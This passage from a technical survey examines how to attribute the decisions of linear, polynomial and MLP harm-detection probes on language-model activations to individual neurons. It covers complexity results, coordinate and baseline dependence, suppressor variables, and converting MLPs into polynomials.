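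where $h_k$ is zero if the gate never switches. This has the same form as the polynomial probe's pair formula, with $v_k h_k$ in place of the fixed coefficient $\lambda_r$. So an MLP probe can have a formula for pair shares after all, and it costs only 257 multiply-adds per pair. The difference is that $h_k$ depends on the whole activation vector, so the coefficient for a pair changes from prompt to prompt.

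For $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), the gate switches a third of the way along the line, and the pair's share is about 0.49, compared with 1 under inclusion-exclusion. For the hidden unit with 20 neurons, the method assigns 2.8 of the total of 19 to pairs and the other 16.2 to single neurons, even though each neuron alone scores zero. The shares still add up to the total because the method divides interactions among three or more neurons between the pairs and the single neurons.

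It can also miss interactions. If a probe has no biases, none of its gates switches between a baseline of zero and the prompt, so every $h_k$ is zero and so is every pair's share. Yet $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ at (3, 1) has an interaction of −1 by inclusion-exclusion. Smoothing doesn't really solve this, because the pair's share shrinks as the smoothed probe gets closer to the real one, from about −0.24 at a SoftPlus sharpness of 10 to about −0.05 at a sharpness of 100.

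Janizek and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians worked well on simulated data, where they knew the true interactions. They trained a network on a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features, then compared how quickly each method identified the largest ones. For interactions of the form $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$, Integrated Hessians beat every other method except the much slower sampled Shapley interaction index. The simulated functions contained only pairwise interactions, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a probe that also has interactions among more than two features.

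### An experiment on GPT-2

Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed tested several of these methods on real probes in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Their probes read the last token's activations at layer 7, after a sparse autoencoder had converted them into 32,768 features, most of which are zero on any given sentence. The probes' inputs are features instead of neurons, but the attribution problem is the same.

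The linear probe could use all 32,768 features and gave nonzero weights to about 1,400. For the MLP probe, Xie and Al-Moubayed kept only the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. The MLP probe had 32 hidden ReLU units and was slightly less accurate than the linear probe, at 73.5% versus 76.1%.

They then calculated each feature's share of the logit with SHAP (a family of methods for estimating Shapley values), Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input. All three give identical results for a linear probe, but for the MLP probe, even though it was tiny, the methods ranked the 116 features quite differently. The rank correlation was 0.80 between the two gradient methods, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. The overall size of a feature's input weights was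 almost unrelated to any of these rankings, with correlations of at most 0.04, so it was no substitute for any of the three methods.

To test whether the highly ranked features mattered, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and let the rest of the model run. They measured the effect by how much GPT-2 then favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. In the table below, *importance* is the rank correlation between the sizes of the features' attributions and the sizes of their effects, while *direction* also takes the signs into account. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

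| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear, probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP, size of input weights | −0.011 | not applicable |

For the MLP probe, the best methods had importance correlations of about 0.28, and no method predicted the direction of the effect. The linear probe's attributions did no better on the same test, even though they were exact, so these poor results aren't evidence that MLP probes are hard to attribute.

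The effects in the table are on GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately did not measure effects on the probe's score, so their experiment does not test whether an attribution is faithful to an MLP probe. To test that, they would have needed to ablate features in the probe's input and measure the change in its logit, which is much easier than intervening in the language model.

The failure on direction may also arise because the attributions in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, measured relative to a background of 100 sentences from the same collection. For the linear probe, a feature's average share is its weight times the difference between its means in the two samples. That difference is mostly sampling noise, so its sign is close to random, and the shares would probably fail the test however well they described individual sentences. SHAP on the MLP probe has much the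 same problem, because a Shapley value changes sign when the sentence and the background swap places. The raw weights of the linear probe don't have this problem, which would explain why they did so much better on direction.

Attributions for individual sentences avoid the averaging, and an operator would use them to explain a flag. Among the features active in a sentence, the linear probe's attribution shares had an average correlation of 0.20 with the size of GPT-2's response and 0.14 with its direction, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the MLP probe. Neither probe's shares would be much use for predicting what GPT-2 does.

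Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. They deleted the only emotive word from some sentences, and added a clause such as "it was" followed by an emotive word to other, neutral sentences. They then used AUROC to measure how well the attributions picked out the features whose activations had changed. AUROC is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment. These figures appear to be for the linear probe, since the results group all three methods together and the methods coincide only for a linear probe.

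GPT-2's own output moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a feature that responded to the deleted word is probably inactive in the edited sentence, so it has little activation to attribute. An operator could have the same difficulty explaining why any type of probe did *not* flag a prompt.

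These results come from one model, one layer and one task, and some depend on how the test was run. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features at every token instead of only at the last, the linear probe's importance correlation stayed significant but none of the MLP probe's did. When they repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no result for either probe was significant after correction.

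### Questions that are hard for every method

Sampling gives approximate answers, but computer scientists have also studied whether exact ones can be computed in a reasonable time. A problem is in *P* if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is in *NP* if a "yes" answer has evidence that someone can check in polynomial time, and in *coNP* if a "no" answer does. *#P* consists of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem. $\Sigma_2^p$ is like NP, except that checking the evidence may itself require solving an NP problem. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Researchers generally believe that problems that are hard for any of these classes except P have no polynomial-time solution.

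*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares linear classifiers with ReLU networks on questions about a single decision, using inputs that are all 0 or 1. For a probe, 1 can stand for a neuron's actual activation and 0 for its baseline, so the questions become questions about ablation.

| Question about a flagged prompt | Linear probe | MLP probe |
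|---|---|---|
| Can ablating at most $k$ neurons reverse the flag? | P | NP-complete |
| Do these neurons guarantee the flag, whichever others someone ablates? | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ neurons guarantee the flag in this way? | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many of the possible combinations of ablations leave the flag in place? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With a linear probe, the operator can answer the first three questions by sorting the neurons by their shares. For example, to reverse a flag with the fewest ablations, the operator can ablate the neurons with the largest positive shares first, until the logit drops below the threshold. This doesn't always work for an MLP probe, because removing one neuron can change what the others contribute.

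In the table, the fourth question is equally hard for linear classifiers and MLPs, but Barceló and colleagues show that a polynomial-time method can approximate the count for a linear classifier to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for MLPs.

The first question is hard even for a probe with a single hidden layer. Any network of points and lines can be turned into such a probe, which reads one neuron per point, each with an activation of 1. For each line, the probe has a hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(z_i + z_j - 1)$, where $i$ and $j$ are the points at its ends, and the logit is the sum of the hidden units minus 0.5. To make the logit negative, an operator has to switch off every hidden unit, which means ablating the neuron for at least one end of every line. Finding the smallest set of points that touches every line is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard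 and which Barceló and colleagues also use in their proof.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for similar reasons. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees, but not for networks with sigmoid units unless P equals coNP. The hardness result holds even for the simplest version, Shapley values with a single fixed baseline. The proof uses weighted voting, where voters can hold different numbers of votes and a proposal needs a set number to pass. Deciding whether a particular voter can never affect the result is coNP-complete, and a voter can never affect the result exactly when their Shapley value is zero.

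Their theorems cover sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks, but the same argument works for the logit of an ordinary MLP probe. Two hidden units are enough to run the vote:

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i n_i z_i - q + 1\Big) - \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i n_i z_i - q\Big)$$

If $q$ and every $n_i$ are whole numbers and every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the proposal passes and 0 when it fails. A fast method for computing the exact Shapley values of any MLP probe would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any given voter is powerless.

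*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) examines whether depth or width makes Shapley values hard to compute for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Limiting the depth doesn't help, since the values are hard to compute even with one hidden layer. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the width, the number of units in a layer, is limited. Roughly, this is because a program can go through the inputs one by one and keep only a running count for each hidden unit.

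The number of combinations of counts still grows exponentially with the width $W$, so the running time includes a factor of $R^W$, where $R$ limits how high each unit has to count. With 257 hidden units, this factor is more than $10^{77}$ even if $R$ is 2. The result also relies on small weights. Computing exact Shapley values is hard even for the two-unit voting network, because the numbers of votes can be enormous.

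The difficulty of computing Shapley values also depends on which output the analyst explains. For a linear probe's logit, they are trivial to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that the sigmoid alone makes the problem #P-hard if the analyst explains the probability instead and replaces absent neurons with random values rather than a fixed baseline.

### The same questions for a polynomial probe

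Shapley values are much easier to compute for polynomials. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) proves that, for independent features, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for a class of models exactly when the models' average outputs can. The same holds for the corresponding measures of interaction between features. A polynomial's average output is simple to compute because the average of a product of independent neurons is the product of their averages. If the maximum degree is fixed, the number of products grows only as a fixed power of the number of neurons.

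With a single baseline, the argument is more direct. The Shapley value splits each product equally among its neurons, so an analyst can add up each neuron's shares across the list of products.

For the degree-5 TPC on Gemma 3, that list has around $4 \times 10^{16}$ entries, which is polynomial in theory but hopeless in practice. Fortunately the compressed form provides a shortcut. Take one degree-3 component and let $a_j = u_{jr}z_j$ be neuron $j$'s part of the weighted sum. Neuron $i$'s exact Shapley share of $(a_1 + \dots + a_D)^3$ is

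$$a_i^3 + \tfrac{3}{2}a_i^2 P + a_i P^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i Q$$

where $P$ is the sum of $a_j$ over all the other neurons and $Q$ is the sum of $a_j^2$. Both sums take a single pass through the neurons. Similar formulas with sums of higher powers cover degrees 4 and 5, so all 5,376 exact shares for a prompt take perhaps tens of millions of operations. For this question, the polynomial has a real advantage over the MLP probe, which offers only estimates at a similar or somewhat higher cost.

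The advantage disappears when an operator wants to know which neurons could reverse a flag. In the vertex-cover example, replacing each hidden unit $\text{ReLU}(z_i + z_j - 1)$ with the product $z_i z_j$ turns the probe into a degree-2 polynomial that shows every pair's share. Finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate is still just as hard, because the two expressions are equal whenever both activations are 0 or 1.

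Finding the smallest set of neurons that guarantees a flag is also hard for degree-2 polynomials, even for a TPC with only one component. Consider

$$f(z) = (3z_1 + 5z_2 + 8z_3 + 13z_4 - T)^2 - 0.5$$

with all four activations at 1 and a flag whenever the logit is positive. Ablation reverses the flag only if the numbers that remain add up to exactly $T$. No selection of 3, 5, 8 and 13 adds up to 17, so with $T = 17$ the flag stands whatever anyone ablates, and the smallest set that guarantees it is empty. With $T = 16$, ablating neuron 4 leaves 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 and reverses the flag. The operator then has to hold at least two neurons in place, such as 2 and 4, to guarantee it.

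With four neurons, this is easy to work out by hand. With thousands of neurons and large numbers, deciding whether some selection adds up to a target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A fast method for finding the smallest guaranteeing set of every degree-2 polynomial would also solve subset-sum quickly, because the answer depends only on whether that set is empty. So even with an exact share for every pair, it can still be hard to work out what the pairs do in combination.

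All of these are worst-case results, and the worst cases don't look much like trained probes. The subset-sum example needs weights with very many digits, and the vertex-cover polynomial may need far more than the TPC's 64 components. The voting example is hard because it requires distinguishing a Shapley value of zero from an extremely small one. An operator has little reason to care about that difference, and random orderings would estimate either value as approximately zero. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and they don't present it as a definitive measure of interpretability. Their own results support this caution, since finding the smallest guaranteeing set is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to read.

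*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that, for a single prediction, no efficient method can always find a guaranteeing set of features within any fixed factor of the smallest possible size. However, efficient methods can find a set of features that preserves the model's decisions on average over a fixed collection of examples and is within a constant factor of the smallest such set, even for neural networks.

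For a single flag, an operator can still make a reasonable guess at a small set of neurons whose ablation reverses it. With either kind of probe, they can rank the neurons by estimated share, ablate them from the top until the logit falls below the threshold, and then try restoring each one to see whether its ablation was needed. The set may not be the smallest that works, but one more run of the probe can confirm that ablating it reverses the flag.

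## Why exact attribution to neurons can still mislead

Every attribution so far has assigned shares to neurons or sets of neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector, and a single coordinate may not be a sensible unit for explaining a decision. Writing the same vector in other coordinates or measuring it from another baseline changes the shares, even though the probe still gives every prompt the same score. Linear, polynomial and MLP probes all have this problem.

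### The same probe in rotated coordinates

Take a polynomial probe whose score is just $z_1z_2$, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and multiplying out gives

$$z_1z_2 = \frac{u^2 - v^2}{2}$$

At $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, the score is 2. In the original coordinates, neither neuron has a share of its own, and the whole score goes to the pair. In the rotated coordinates, $u$ gets 2.25, $v$ gets −0.25, and there is no joint share. Both attributions add up to the score, and each correctly predicts the effect of setting its own coordinates to zero.

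For a degree-2 polynomial, some rotation of the coordinates always removes every interaction, because the pair weights form a symmetric matrix and, by the spectral theorem, a rotation can make any such matrix diagonal. The earlier three-neuron probe of rank 2 had six degree-2 shares. After this rotation it has two, 2.49 and −0.69, which add up to the same total of 1.8. The degree-2 part of the Gemma probe has rank 64, so its 14.4 million pair shares would become at most 64 single-coordinate terms. At degree 3 and above, a rotation usually can't remove all the interactions.

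Rotation changes the other probes' attributions just as much. For a linear probe that computes $z_1 + z_2$, the two neurons get shares of 2 and 1 at the same activations, but the score is also $\sqrt{2}\,u$, so in rotated coordinates $u$ gets all 3. The MLP hidden unit that adds up 20 neurons and subtracts 1 produced over a million interactions, but it produces none when one axis lies along the sum of the neurons, because it then depends on a single coordinate.

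### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

Explaining probes in terms of neurons would be justified if individual neurons had a special role in the language model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives the usual argument that they don't. Each layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through weight matrices, so a developer could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix to compensate, and get a model that produces the same outputs from completely different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues did this to a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, and its performance barely changed.

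Yet the coordinates of trained models do look unusual. In large models, some coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in the model they studied. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the coordinates were arbitrary, each feature would spread over many of them, and the kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3.

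Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally blamed Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no such per-weight scaling. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3 with Adam but stayed at about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that applying Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates nearly eliminates the outliers.

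These experiments explain why some coordinates are large, but a large coordinate needn't mean anything. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for meaning more directly in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They gave 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each neuron in one model to its most correlated neuron in the other, and checked the match on held-out sentences. They then repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's coordinates.

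The average correlation was 0.27 with the original neurons and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher for the original neurons in all 12 pairs. The original neurons also matched linguistic features, such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words, slightly better than randomly rotated coordinates. Their advantage over random rotation was close to zero before training and grew during training. But a rotation that de Varda and colleagues optimised for the purpose did far better than the original neurons in every comparison with models or features. They call the neuron coordinates "partially canonical".

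When they fitted linear predictors of these features, the weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original basis than in random rotations of it. So a linear probe's list of neuron shares is probably somewhat shorter than the list for arbitrary coordinates would be.

Other evidence favours directions, meaning weighted sums of many neurons, as the natural units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, on Claude 3 Sonnet. These directions, called features, didn't correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature a model reads out linearly must lie in a fixed subspace, often a single direction. The readout's weights define that direction, and the proof gives no reason for it to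 line up with a neuron.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that individual coordinates stay strongly correlated from layer to layer. Each layer only adds to a running total, so we would expect the same of any fixed direction, and the correlation doesn't seem to favour neurons in particular.

Neurons seem to be slightly better units of explanation than randomly chosen axes and much worse than well-chosen ones. Explaining a probe's flag by neurons therefore carries some information, but there is little reason to expect that each neuron represents a concept.

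### Where zero is

Attributions also depend on the baseline. Suppose the probe again computes $z_1z_2$, but each neuron's average activation is 1 and an operator measures contributions from there. Writing $z_1 = 1 + a$ and $z_2 = 1 + b$ gives

$$z_1z_2 = 1 + a + b + ab$$

The two neurons now have their own terms only because the baseline moved. For activations of 3 and 2, the score is 6 and the shares are as follows.

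| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 jointly | 6 | 2 |
| Total change from baseline | 6 | 5 |

The weight on the product is 1 in both cases, although the pair's share falls from 6 to 2. In polynomials of higher degree, the pair weights also change with the baseline, because expanding $z_1z_2z_3$ around (1, 1, 1) produces the terms $ab$, $ac$ and $bc$. In a degree-5 probe, only the weights on products of degree 5 don't depend on the baseline.

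Each neuron's share of a linear probe's score depends on the baseline, even though the probe's weights don't. If a neuron has a weight of 1, an activation of 2 and an average activation of 3, its share is 2 when measured from zero and −1 when measured from the average. Outlier coordinates can make this worse. With a baseline of zero, a neuron with a weight of 0.1 and an activation near 50 on every prompt gets a share of about 5 on harmful and harmless prompts alike, so its share is effectively part of the probe's constant term.

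Oldfield and colleagues apply feature scaling from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, before training their probes, but don't specify which kind. The most common choice is standardisation, which replaces each activation with

$$x_i = \frac{z_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's mean over the training prompts and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ doesn't affect the shares, since the weight on $x_i$ is larger by the same factor. Subtracting $m_i$ does. A baseline of $x = 0$ then represents the average training prompt, a blend of harmful and harmless requests that no real prompt needs to resemble. Another scikit-learn option maps each neuron's training range onto the interval from 0 to 1, so zero would be the lowest value that the neuron reached in training.

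Standardisation would also change what a pair's share means. Oldfield and colleagues interpret the positive share of neurons 4830 and 2483 on the nuclear-bomb prompt as meaning that the presence of this combination was evidence of harm. With standardised activations, two neurons that are both *below* average have the same positive product as two that are both above. The pair could therefore have raised the score because both neurons were unusually low. (This can happen without standardisation too, since residual-stream activations can be negative.)

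For a polynomial, it is easy to change the baseline after training. If $m$ is the new baseline in the coordinates that the probe reads, neuron $i$'s linear weight in a degree-2 TPC becomes

$$w_i + 2\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\, u_{ir}\,(m \cdot u_r)$$

and the pair weights stay the same. An operator could therefore use the average of ordinary customer traffic as the baseline, which seems a better fit for the question of why the probe flagged this prompt and not a typical one. The new attribution would be as exact as the old one, and could rank the neurons quite differently.

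### A neuron that only cancels noise

Even with settled coordinates and a sensible baseline, a large share doesn't show that a neuron carries information about harm. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a two-feature example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. Let $s$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and let $d$ be something unrelated to harm, such as how formal the writing is. Suppose that

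$$z_1 = s + d, \qquad z_2 = d$$

Neuron 2 has no information about harm, but a linear probe that computes $z_1 - z_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly, because subtracting $z_2$ cancels the noise in $z_1$.

| Prompt | $d$ | Share of neuron 1 | Share of neuron 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Harmful | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Harmless | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

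On the harmful prompt with $d = -2$, the attribution assigns the entire positive score to neuron 2, while neuron 1, the only neuron with any signal, appears to count against the flag. The attribution is still exactly right about the probe, since setting neuron 2 to zero would lower the logit by 2 and reverse the decision.

Statisticians call a feature like neuron 2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good diagnostic model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading, and age gets a sizeable weight even though it doesn't predict the disease.

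An operator who misreads such a weight could easily make the probe worse. They might see that neuron 2 tracks formality and remove it as a spurious cue. If $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, removing it would take the probe from making no errors to misclassifying about 31% of prompts.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues show that when the noise in the two features is correlated, the best possible linear classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. The suppressor also scores as important in tests that remove or shuffle it. These tests are a standard check of whether an attribution is faithful, so an attribution can pass them and still lead to the same mistake. They conclude that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That is a little strong, because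 the model's computation is still clear, and the mistake comes from assuming that it shows where the information is.

One remedy is to calculate the covariance between each neuron and the probe's logit, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. In the example, this is 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. The pattern shows which neurons vary with the logit, but it isn't an attribution, since its values don't add up to the logit and can be large for a neuron that the probe doesn't use. An operator who wants to know both what the probe used and where the signal is would need both the attribution and the pattern.

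Polynomial probes can use suppressors inside their products. A probe that computes $(z_1 - z_2)z_3$ has one term for neurons 1 and 3 and another for neurons 2 and 3, and the second may exist only to cancel noise in the first. In the Gemma demonstration, neuron 4830's pair shares have mixed signs. This could come from such cancellation or from a difference in meaning, and the shares alone don't show which.

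### What coordinate changes leave intact

Lee and Kondor use the dependence on coordinates to argue for polynomial probes. They start with two language models that give identical outputs on every input. If a probe can detect a property in one model, a probe of the same kind should be able to detect it in the other, even if the models store their information in different coordinates.

They prove that the final hidden states of two such models must be related by an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). The proof assumes that both models have hidden states of the same width, that these states span the whole space, and that the readout matrices, which turn hidden states into output scores, have full rank. Each output score is a known weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, so with enough independent scores, one can solve for one model's coordinates in terms of the other's.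 The map can include a shift because a change in the readout's biases can compensate for it.

A suitable family of probes should therefore be *stable* under affine changes of coordinates. For any probe in the family and any such change, the family should contain a probe that gives each input the same score in the new coordinates as the original probe gave it in the old ones. Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, to formalise the idea that a probe should be shallow. Apart from the trivial family that contains only the zero function, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case.

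The proof first shows that a finite-dimensional family that is stable under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials (including sines and cosines) and products of the two. Stretching the coordinates then rules out the exponentials, because a family containing $e^x$ would also have to contain $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, and no finite-dimensional space contains all of these. Finally, mixing the coordinates of any one polynomial of the highest degree generates every other product of that degree.

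This is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it may seem. A change of coordinates turns an MLP probe with 257 hidden units into another of the same size, so MLPs of a fixed size are stable too. They fail the other condition because the sum of two such probes may need 514 hidden units, and adding more probes keeps increasing the number. The compressed TPC also fails it, since the sum of two probes of rank 64 can have rank 128. The theorem instead covers the full space of degree-5 polynomials, which has a finite but very large number of dimensions, about $4 \times 10^{16}$ on Gemma 3.

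Lee and Kondor's second result does apply to compressed polynomials. If $z = Az'$ for an invertible matrix $A$, each component of the polynomial changes as follows:

$$\lambda_r (z \cdot u_r)^k = \lambda_r \big(z' \cdot A^{\top} u_r\big)^k$$

So there are still 64 components, but with different vectors. Lee and Kondor prove this for the ordinary CP form, and the same calculation works for the symmetric one. The calculation covers only linear maps applied to terms of a single degree. A shift also produces terms of lower degree, so Lee and Kondor add an unrestricted lower-degree polynomial to make the family stable under all affine changes.

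The number of nonzero products, by contrast, can change with the coordinates. Replacing $z_1$ with $z_1 + z_2$ turns the single term $z_1^2$ into $z_1^2 + 2z_1z_2 + z_2^2$. Lee and Kondor demonstrate the difference in a regression task with 64 coordinates and 20 random affine changes of coordinates. A full degree-2 polynomial converted to each new set of coordinates reproduced its original scores to within about $10^{-11}$. A sparse probe restricted to the same 50 products had an average $R^2$ of −18.3, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the mean gives 0.

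The theorem therefore supports polynomials as a family only if the coordinates are arbitrary. But then the weight on the product of neurons 4830 and 2483 is arbitrary too, as is whether a probe has few or many such products, which undermines explanations based on individual pairs of neurons. Someone who rejects this assumption because neurons do matter can take pair weights more seriously, but can no longer use the theorem as a reason to prefer polynomials.

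The weighted sums inside a probe, by contrast, have the same values in any coordinates. The degree-5 TPC and the matching MLP probe have almost the same number of these sums, so an explanation in terms of directions would be about equally long for both, and equally exact. The polynomial's advantage is that it gives an explicit weight for each combination of coordinates, but only after someone has chosen the coordinates.

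It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real probes. Lee and Kondor prove the affine symmetry only at the final readout layer, while the Gemma demonstration used a layer well before the end. They acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries. The rotation experiment by Elhage and colleagues suggests that at least rotations are harmless throughout a model with suitable normalisation. Rotational symmetry is enough to make pair weights depend on the choice of coordinates, but not to single out polynomials.

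### In a fixed model, the coordinates are fixed

There is a good defense of neuron attribution. An operator monitors one deployed model, whose coordinates don't change, and the probe does read those 5,376 numbers. The examples with rotations, baselines and suppressors do not disprove the pair shares that Oldfield and colleagues report for their probe.

Exact attribution to neurons is enough for some of an operator's purposes. Comparing the shares of a false alarm with those of a real emergency works in any fixed coordinates, including neurons, and so does checking whether a new version of the probe relies on different neurons from the old one. Neuron coordinates are the right choice if the developer wants to edit or ablate individual neurons in the model.

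Lee and Kondor respond that fixing a model doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents. If a developer rotated the deployed model's coordinates and converted the probe to match, every output and flag would stay the same, but an auditor who asked which neurons caused a flag would get a different list. Developers may have a practical reason to do this. *S2D* (2026), which aims to make models easier to run at low numerical precision, cites evidence that such rotations remove outliers without reducing performance.

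Retraining has a larger effect, because it changes what the neurons respond to. De Varda and colleagues compared two copies of a 160-million-parameter model trained with different random seeds. Even after they matched each neuron to its closest counterpart in the other copy, the average correlation was only 0.30. An operator who had worked out what neuron 4830 usually responds to would probably have to repeat that work for the next model, whichever kind of probe they used.

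## Ways to get a traceable nonlinear probe, and what they cost

An operator who already has an MLP probe can approximate it with a polynomial and use the polynomial's weights to explain the probe's decisions. This leaves part of the logit unexplained, because the polynomial never matches the MLP exactly. An operator who can train a new probe can avoid that problem by building the probe from products of weighted sums instead of ReLU units. The weights then describe the interactions between neurons exactly, but the probe might be worse at detecting harmful prompts.

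### Approximating a trained MLP

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the polynomial whose output has the smallest mean squared difference from that of an MLP with one hidden layer. This polynomial depends on the distribution of inputs, which they assume is Gaussian. Under that assumption, an analyst can calculate the polynomial's weights directly from the MLP's, without training.

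The degree-2 weights of a ReLU probe have a short formula. Let hidden unit $k$ have input weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and output weight $v_k$, and let $p_k(0)$ be the probability density of $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ at zero. Roughly, $p_k(0)$ measures how often prompts put this sum near zero, where the ReLU switches on or off.

The derivation uses Stein's lemma, by which the covariance between a function of Gaussian inputs and any one input depends only on the function's average slopes. Applying the lemma twice shows that the function's covariance with a product of two inputs depends only on its average second derivatives. The error of the best quadratic can't correlate with any product $z_iz_j$, because adjusting that product's weight would then reduce the error. The quadratic must therefore have the same average second derivatives as the MLP.

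Those averages can be derived from the slope of unit $k$'s contribution with respect to neuron $i$. The slope is $v_k w_{ki}$ when the gate is open and zero when it is closed, so its average is $v_k w_{ki}$ times the probability that the gate is open. Raising neuron $j$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ on every prompt raises the unit's sum by $w_{kj}\varepsilon$. This raises the probability of an open gate by $p_k(0)\,w_{kj}\,\varepsilon$, because the gate opens only on prompts where the sum was just below zero. The average slope therefore changes at the rate $v_k\,p_k(0)\,w_{ki}\,w_{kj}$. This rate is the average second derivative over prompts, and it is an ordinary number even though the second derivative on any single prompt is zero or undefined.

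A quadratic $z^\top M z$ with symmetric weights has second derivatives $2M_{ij}$, so

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k v_k\, p_k(0)\, w_k w_k^\top, \qquad z^\top M z = \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2} v_k\, p_k(0)\,(w_k \cdot z)^2$$

This is the symmetric CP form of a TPC's degree-2 term, with one component per hidden unit. The share of a pair of neurons is

$$\Big(\sum_k v_k\, p_k(0)\, w_{ki} w_{kj}\Big) z_i z_j$$

which takes 257 multiply-adds for the MLP probe on Gemma 3. Integrated Hessians gave a very similar formula, but its coefficients changed from prompt to prompt. Here they depend only on the distribution of prompts, so each pair of neurons has a fixed weight.

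The density also corrects two errors that Neural Interaction Detection makes when it ranks interactions from the weights alone. The unit $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 + 100)$ gets practically no pair weight for ordinary activations, because its sum is almost never near zero. The function $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2) - \text{ReLU}(-z_1 - z_2)$ is linear, and its pair weights cancel because its two units have the same density at zero and opposite output weights.

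Under the Gaussian assumption, an operator needs only the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each hidden unit's sum, which take one pass through the training prompts:

$$p_k(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma_k\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m_k^2/2\sigma_k^2}$$

### What the approximation leaves out

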